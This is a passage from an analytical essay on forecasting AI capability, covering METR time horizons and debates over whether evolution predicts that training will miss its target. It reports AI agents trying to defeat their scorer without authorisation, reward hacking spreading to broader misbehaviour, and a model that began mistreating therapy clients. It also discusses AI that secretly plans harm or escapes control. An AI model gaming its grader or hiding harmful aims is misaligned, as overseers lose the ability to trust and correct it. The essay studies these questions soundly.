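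The results also depend heavily on the kind of task. A January 2026 note by a main author of the original paper (METR, 2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to use for RL, so scores may overstate how well models do on real work, according to the note. Models did worse on some of the new tasks, which call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

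OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how large the gap between benchmarks and real work could be. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. That puts the 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the benchmark trend is badly misleading about real work. The data are certainly a reason not to assume that a system with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week. But OpenAI's agents also improved quickly, nearly tripling their success rate on the longer tasks in seven months.

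Even with these problems, time horizons are better evidence of a system's power than the amount of training it received. They reflect everything that affects performance, including pretraining, the RL method, the agent's tools and how long it can think. A forecast based on training has to estimate each of their effects separately.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the results METR released in January 2026, attributed the recent tenfold yearly growth to RL and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth per year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

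METR's study of Anthropic gives another reason not to infer a system's power from the scale of its training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up and called the 80% very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

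## Arguments from weaker to stronger optimising forces

The scale of training is a poor guide to how powerful a system will be, but many arguments about advanced AI still rest on comparing one optimising force with another. The reasoning is usually that a weak force produced X, so a stronger one will produce at least as much X. The weak force is most often evolution, and sometimes today's training.

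Suppose a farmer saves seed from taller maize plants without being very strict about it, and over some years the crop gains 10 cm. A seed company that selects ten times as hard might expect to gain 100 cm. Its forecast needs four premises:

1. Comparable measures of strength. "Ten times as hard" has to mean the same thing in both cases, such as a selection differential ten times as large.
2. The same reachable designs. If the company's plants are genetically identical, choosing among them will achieve nothing.
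3. The same direction of selection. If the company selects for oil content, its maize may not get any taller.
4. An effect that keeps growing with strength. Very tall plants fall over, and the inherited variation in height may run out.

The forecast also assumes that the farmer's selection caused the gain. If a run of wet summers caused it instead, the company has no selection effect to scale up.

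Arguments about AI have trouble with the first item on this list, because estimates of how much information natural selection can add per generation range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, and nobody has measured training and evolution by the same definition. Some of the arguments can still work, because they depend only on which force is stronger, not on how much stronger it is.

### Evolution produced intelligence, so engineers can too

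The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human intelligence to the flight of birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two ways to support the inference from evolution's success to ours.

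One argument is that the problem can't be very difficult, since evolution, a blind process, solved it. This assumes that engineers can solve any problem that evolution can solve without extraordinary luck. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, any support for that assumption has to come from outside the argument. Someone optimistic enough to think engineers could solve problems that evolution never could doesn't need the evidence from evolution.

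The other version of the argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world has about 10¹⁹ insects, which would have 10²⁴ neurons in total if each had as many as a fruit fly, about 10⁵. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computers would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends enormously on the level of detail, and the final estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Multiplying their inputs seems to give about 10³⁴ at the lower end, which would make the task even harder.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. At the rate ordinary computers had recently been improving, a century of progress would multiply that speed by about 10¹⁵, just enough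 to reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could search for intelligence far more efficiently than evolution did. They wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry of cells, or an immune system that keeps up with parasites. They could also select directly for intelligence, whereas in nature a bigger brain uses energy and delays maturity, so it often isn't an advantage overall. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether these savings would reduce the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That is too much uncertainty to compare evolution's search with ours, as this version of the argument requires.

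Today's language models can do much of what human intelligence does, but they learned it largely from text that humans wrote. Their success is therefore good evidence that engineers can build capable systems when evolution has already produced people for those systems to learn from, but much weaker evidence that a search from scratch would succeed.

### Was evolution lucky?

Both versions also assume that evolution's success wasn't a fluke. The fact that we evolved may tell us nothing about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence, because observers only ever see histories that produced observers (an observation selection effect). If intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

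Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever set of observers exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely once you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

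The evolutionary argument looks very safe under SIA. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so SIA favours easy evolution over the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. (SIA doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because fewer civilisations would then take 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did.) But SIA also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Many people take this as a reason to distrust SIA.

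Under SSA, we can still learn from evidence that observers weren't bound to see. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth would make the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because observers can exist without echolocating animals. We can test complex brains in a similar way. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants did too, on their own branches. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals.

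Human intelligence could still have depended on luck at an earlier step, since nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once, or at a later step, since no other lineage has reached our level. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to that level, much as a chess program can't be extended to write novels.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, then among the few planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish within the first fraction x of the available period is about

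xⁿ

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth and may have had 1.1 billion left, so it used about 80% of the available time. With seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be about two in ten billion. We can therefore be fairly confident that our history didn't include hundreds of hard steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

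This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. On planets where intelligence evolves, a step that normally takes a trillion years takes about as long as one that normally takes ten billion, so we can't tell them apart from the record. Timing also provides an argument on the other side. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time intelligence took to evolve here is close to the total time available. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve, we should expect to have appeared earlier. The near-coincidence is less surprising if it typically takes much longer and we are among the rare successes.

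Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that evolution wasn't lucky, and that SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems right. The evidence is best for the stretch of evolution from simple nervous systems to clever animals, which is also the stretch most likely to resemble the work of AI engineers.

### Powerful systems will be heavily optimised

*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will probably have undergone strong and general optimisation. It gives two reasons, either of which would be enough: the practical ways of building such agents tend to involve a lot of optimisation, and an agent that powerful would probably optimise itself.

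The claim would fail only if both reasons failed. In Arbital's scenario for how that could happen, developers use a huge amount of computing power on an algorithm they already understand, and then somehow prevent the result from modifying itself or building other agents.

If the claim is true, weakly optimised systems may be poor guides to the more strongly optimised ones that matter. A safety researcher who finds that today's models behave well would then have learned little about their successors.

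A reader commenting on the article doubts that powerful agents must have been through strong optimisation, and suggests the "Limited Genie", an AI restricted to particular tasks, as a possible exception. The same reader is unsure what "strong" and "general" mean, since the terms could refer to selection in one direction over many generations or to selection on many traits at once.

The ambiguity matters because the lock-opening program took very little optimisation to write but ran a very powerful search. If running that search counts as optimisation, Arbital's claim is close to true by definition. If only the work of writing the program counts, it is an empirical claim about how people build AI, and it has held up well so far, since the most capable models have also had very large amounts of training. The evidence for self-optimisation is weaker. AI now does a good deal of the work in AI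 research, but developers still decide what to do with the results.

Weaker systems are poor guides to stronger ones only if the property we care about changes as optimisation increases, which happens in some cases but not others. Early behaviour was a poor guide to later behaviour in the Qwen model that suddenly began to mistreat some of its therapy clients halfway through training. But Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to weak best-of-n selection and correctly predicted the results of much stronger selection. So researchers have to check whether a particular property holds steady, rather than assume it changes because future systems will be more optimised. Anthropic's reluctance to extend its reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 to every future model is therefore sensible.

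People who use evolution to argue for pessimism should also be careful with this argument. If we can learn little about the products of strong optimisation from the products of weak optimisation, and evolution was a weak optimiser, then we can learn little about advanced AI from human beings.

### Evolution missed its target, so training will miss too

Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They think that if we build superhuman AI, we will by default lose control of it, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. They apply this to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Their fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on the familiar comparison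 with evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia debate this argument. Doomimir uses evolution because it is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. He thinks the gap between what the process selects for and what the creature wants grows as the creature gains more options. Parental love used to track the spread of genes quite well, but it does so less well in an industrial society, and would stop doing so altogether if people could upload their minds and leave their DNA behind.

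Simplicia replies that developers routinely train systems for specific tasks and get what they trained for. Researchers who trained a network on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) examined its internals and found that it had learned a method for modular addition. Doomimir accepts this, but says it is a fact about one kind of data and one kind of training, and doesn't show that a general intelligence would want what its makers hoped. He also mentions two selective breeding experiments. When researchers selected insects for living in small groups, the insects began eating larvae instead of having fewer young. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that stopped their neighbours from laying.

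Simplicia agrees with all of this. She thinks such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought about what they are actually selecting for. Natural selection also gave very sparse feedback. It only affected which genes became common, so humans ended up with whatever drives happened to work. Developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, which leaves far less room for strange solutions.

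In effect, Simplicia denies that the two processes select in the same direction, or with the same precision. Doomimir answers that the precision still isn't enough. If a good future requires 100 bits of accuracy in an AI's goals, developers have to hit a target that covers about one part in 10³⁰ of the possibilities, and slightly more human-like behaviour may add only a few bits. Simplicia suspects that the target is larger and that a decent approximation would keep much of the value, but neither of them can measure the target's size.

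Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent differs from evolution in more than its power. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they say that it can learn far more from 1,000 batches of text than natural selection can put into genes in 1,000 generations. They think this makes human-like values less likely in AI. Genes can't specify a whole brain in detail, so natural selection needs compact solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends achieved this more compactly than a complete guide to when lying is safe, which wouldn't have fit. Gradient descent doesn't need this shortcut because it can store much more detail.

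Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that natural selection and gradient descent can reach different designs. Natural selection can alter how genes build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed arrangement of network operations. Even if developers trained AIs in imitation hunter-gatherer tribes, Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't expect the result to be anything like a human.

This is a better argument than the one about condoms, but a different one. Its premises are that many sets of aims can produce the behaviour that training rewards, that few of them are good for us, and that the reasons evolution found one of the kinder ones don't apply. It no longer depends on a stronger force repeating what a weaker one did. Good evidence shows that different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour, as with the agent that could learn to seek either doors or red things. The step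 about compactness is more doubtful. Training also favours simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept, and nobody has shown that it favours them too weakly for an AI to become honest by the same route.

### Modern humans as a new training run

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says the right comparison for the condom example is a developer who trains one model on some data, then trains a fresh copy from scratch on different data. It would be no surprise if the two models behaved differently. People alive today, likewise, started learning at birth from modern experiences, not on the ancient savannah. He therefore thinks the example misdescribes what happened to us when it is told, as it usually is, as a story about one system that was trained in one environment and then had to act in another.

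*My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* makes a similar point about ice cream. Ancestral humans had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against wanting it. But developers can penalise behaviour they dislike when they see it in a model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted for the sake of argument that modern humans are a new training run, and asked why this should reassure anyone. It would mean that a system's aims depend on its learning process and its data, and developers keep changing both as they build more capable models. Pope found the objection baffling because he can't see where else a system's aims could come from. Pope wanted to show that evolution isn't an example of a finished system going wrong in a new environment, and he is right about that, but it doesn't settle Mowshowitz's question of whether AI is safe.

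Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has long disliked the evolution analogy, has a more substantial reply. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he separates the algorithm that plays Pac-Man from the learning algorithm that edits it, and asks what corresponds to each in our own history. In 2025, like Pope, he compared the human genome to a programmer's code and a human lifetime to the training run. The programmer in his version is Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes.

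Humans evolved a powerful learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as a liking for sugar and a dislike of pain. Selection in Africa adjusted those drives until people there reproduced about as well as they could. In 2025, people with the same drives eat ice cream, play video games and use contraception, and some take drugs to suppress the appetite they evolved. Nobody offers their life savings to become a sperm donor, even though donating could give them many more children.

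In this story, it doesn't matter that modern humans are a new training run. Humans changed their own environment by learning and inventing, and the drives that Ev had tested then led to behaviour she hadn't foreseen. An AI that kept learning after its release could do the same. Pope's sharp distinction between training and use would then disappear for AI too.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute that evolution missed its target, since humans have become extremely numerous. Byrnes thinks the question has no answer, because it depends on what we decide Ev wanted. If people one day replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might not mind or she might regard it as a catastrophe, but Byrnes cares only that she would be surprised.

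The argument from evolution to misaligned AI assumes that developers' selection resembles natural selection in direction and coverage, and the evidence is mostly against that. Developers choose the data and rewards, and can correct the behaviour they see. Evolution does show that a selection process can produce a being with its own aims, but experiments on AI can now show this kind of effect more directly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an optimistic essay, acknowledges one of the more worrying findings, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's character far more broadly. A few recent rewards don't usually change humans so much, so we would not have predicted this from the comparison with humans.

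### Will abilities suddenly jump?

Soares predicts that the sharp left turn will also involve a loss of control, because the methods that had kept an AI's aims acceptable will stop working as its abilities spread quickly to many new areas. He thinks something about optimisation in general caused the sudden rise of human abilities and will cause another in AI.

Pope explains the human leap by culture, which let people keep learning that had previously died with each generation. This leaves little for a general tendency to explain. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that such a tendency exists, and that it would have made the leap almost certain. If the leap was only 50% likely without the tendency, observing the leap should raise your estimate to about 33%. But if culture made the leap almost certain even without the tendency, your estimate should stay at 20%.

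Pope illustrates this with a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have been using landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can stop worrying, because the explosions didn't come from a general tendency of cars to explode. Mowshowitz objected that if a leading carmaker really had done this, people would have good reason to trust carmakers less. Pope answered that this would follow only if other companies shared whatever had led the clowns to use landmines.

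The story makes the logic clear, but it also assumes its conclusion, because landmines are easy to identify and leave out. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner optimiser whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. The billionfold gap still looks far-fetched. Poor supervision looks less far-fetched than it did in 2023, now that a group of OpenAI's agents has spent days trying to defeat its scorer without authorisation.

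If AIs speed up progress by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, Pope expects the change to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through it. As evidence, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and says he wouldn't expect any of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the methods. But this is also an argument from weak to strong, because the advances he lists, such as better scaling rules and more efficient training, may not represent what AIs doing research at great speed would find.

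Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor guide but thinks Pope left something out. In his view, open-ended progress requires ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that new ideas can build on old ones. Pope's account of culture concentrates on how people pass ideas on, whereas Byrnes puts more weight on how they judge them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero could improve at chess in a similar way because its programmers gave it the rules, which determine exactly who has won. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without any such check, by noticing which ideas made sense. People can do the same in law or military strategy, where no program can check the answers.

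In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models didn't yet combine all three to any great extent. They could judge ideas, but they couldn't permanently revise what they knew as a result. If a future system could, it might become far more capable without getting any larger. He pointed out that humans today have much the same brains as humans 100,000 years ago. He guessed that the change would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years.

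A critic replied that capabilities had grown smoothly with computing power, so a sudden turn without warning would be surprising. Byrnes answered that this growth had come from people giving models more layers, more data and better training, and was not evidence about a system that could improve by itself. METR's time horizons have grown very quickly but along a fairly regular trend, which both the critic and, if the transition hadn't started, Byrnes would expect. Some of Byrnes's description is probably out of date, since agents can now save notes between sessions.

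The human leap gives us reason to expect an AI leap only if AI training has a bottleneck like the one that culture removed, and the evidence for that is weak. Byrnes's scenario assumes only that models lack a kind of learning that people have. Researchers can investigate that claim without mentioning evolution.

### Evolution missed because it was weak

Some optimists conclude from the same history that training will succeed. Evolution could adjust only genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. On this view, evolution lost control of humans because it was too weak, and developers won't have that problem, at least until they build a system far more powerful than the process that trained it.

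In 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, training would tend to break up the parts of the network behind the plan and reuse them to improve performance. Like the argument about wasted computation, this works only if the plan lowers reward. It might not, because large networks may have capacity to spare and, as one critic observed, the same neurons might also help the model predict the plots of murder mysteries.

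Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and this one start from the same observation and the same premise about which force is stronger, but they reach opposite conclusions. The choice between them therefore can't depend on the strength of the force.

One reply to the optimists, from an online discussion of their argument, is that evolution's failure had nothing to do with a lack of fine control. In the conditions in which they evolved, humans behaved roughly as if they were trying to reproduce, but they stopped when conditions changed. More precise control over their behaviour in the old conditions wouldn't obviously have made it carry over to the new ones.

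The red-door mazes show why. The difference in reward between seeking doors and seeking red things is zero, and if the developer trains 1,000 times as hard, it is 1,000 times zero. Suppose instead that one maze in 1,000 has a blue door. The door-seeker now does slightly better, and a long enough training run can act on the difference. Stronger training helps if the training situations reveal the flaw, and does nothing about it if they don't. (It might still favour one agent for being simpler, but then the developer is relying on the network's preference for simplicity and not on control.)

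The optimists also answer that an AI's aims may carry over to new situations better than its abilities do. People can object to a plague that nobody knows how to make, and developers could likewise teach an AI to have the right preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can yet do. Byrnes accepts that this would work for an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful, but he doubts that developers would know whether they had one, because an AI that keeps learning will discover options and ways of thinking that were absent when they tested it.

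So the optimistic argument depends on precise control during training extending to situations outside it. Experiments only partly support this. In experiments at Anthropic, reward hacking led to misbehaviour far outside the original tasks, even though gradient descent had access to every weight. More varied safety training was one remedy that helped.
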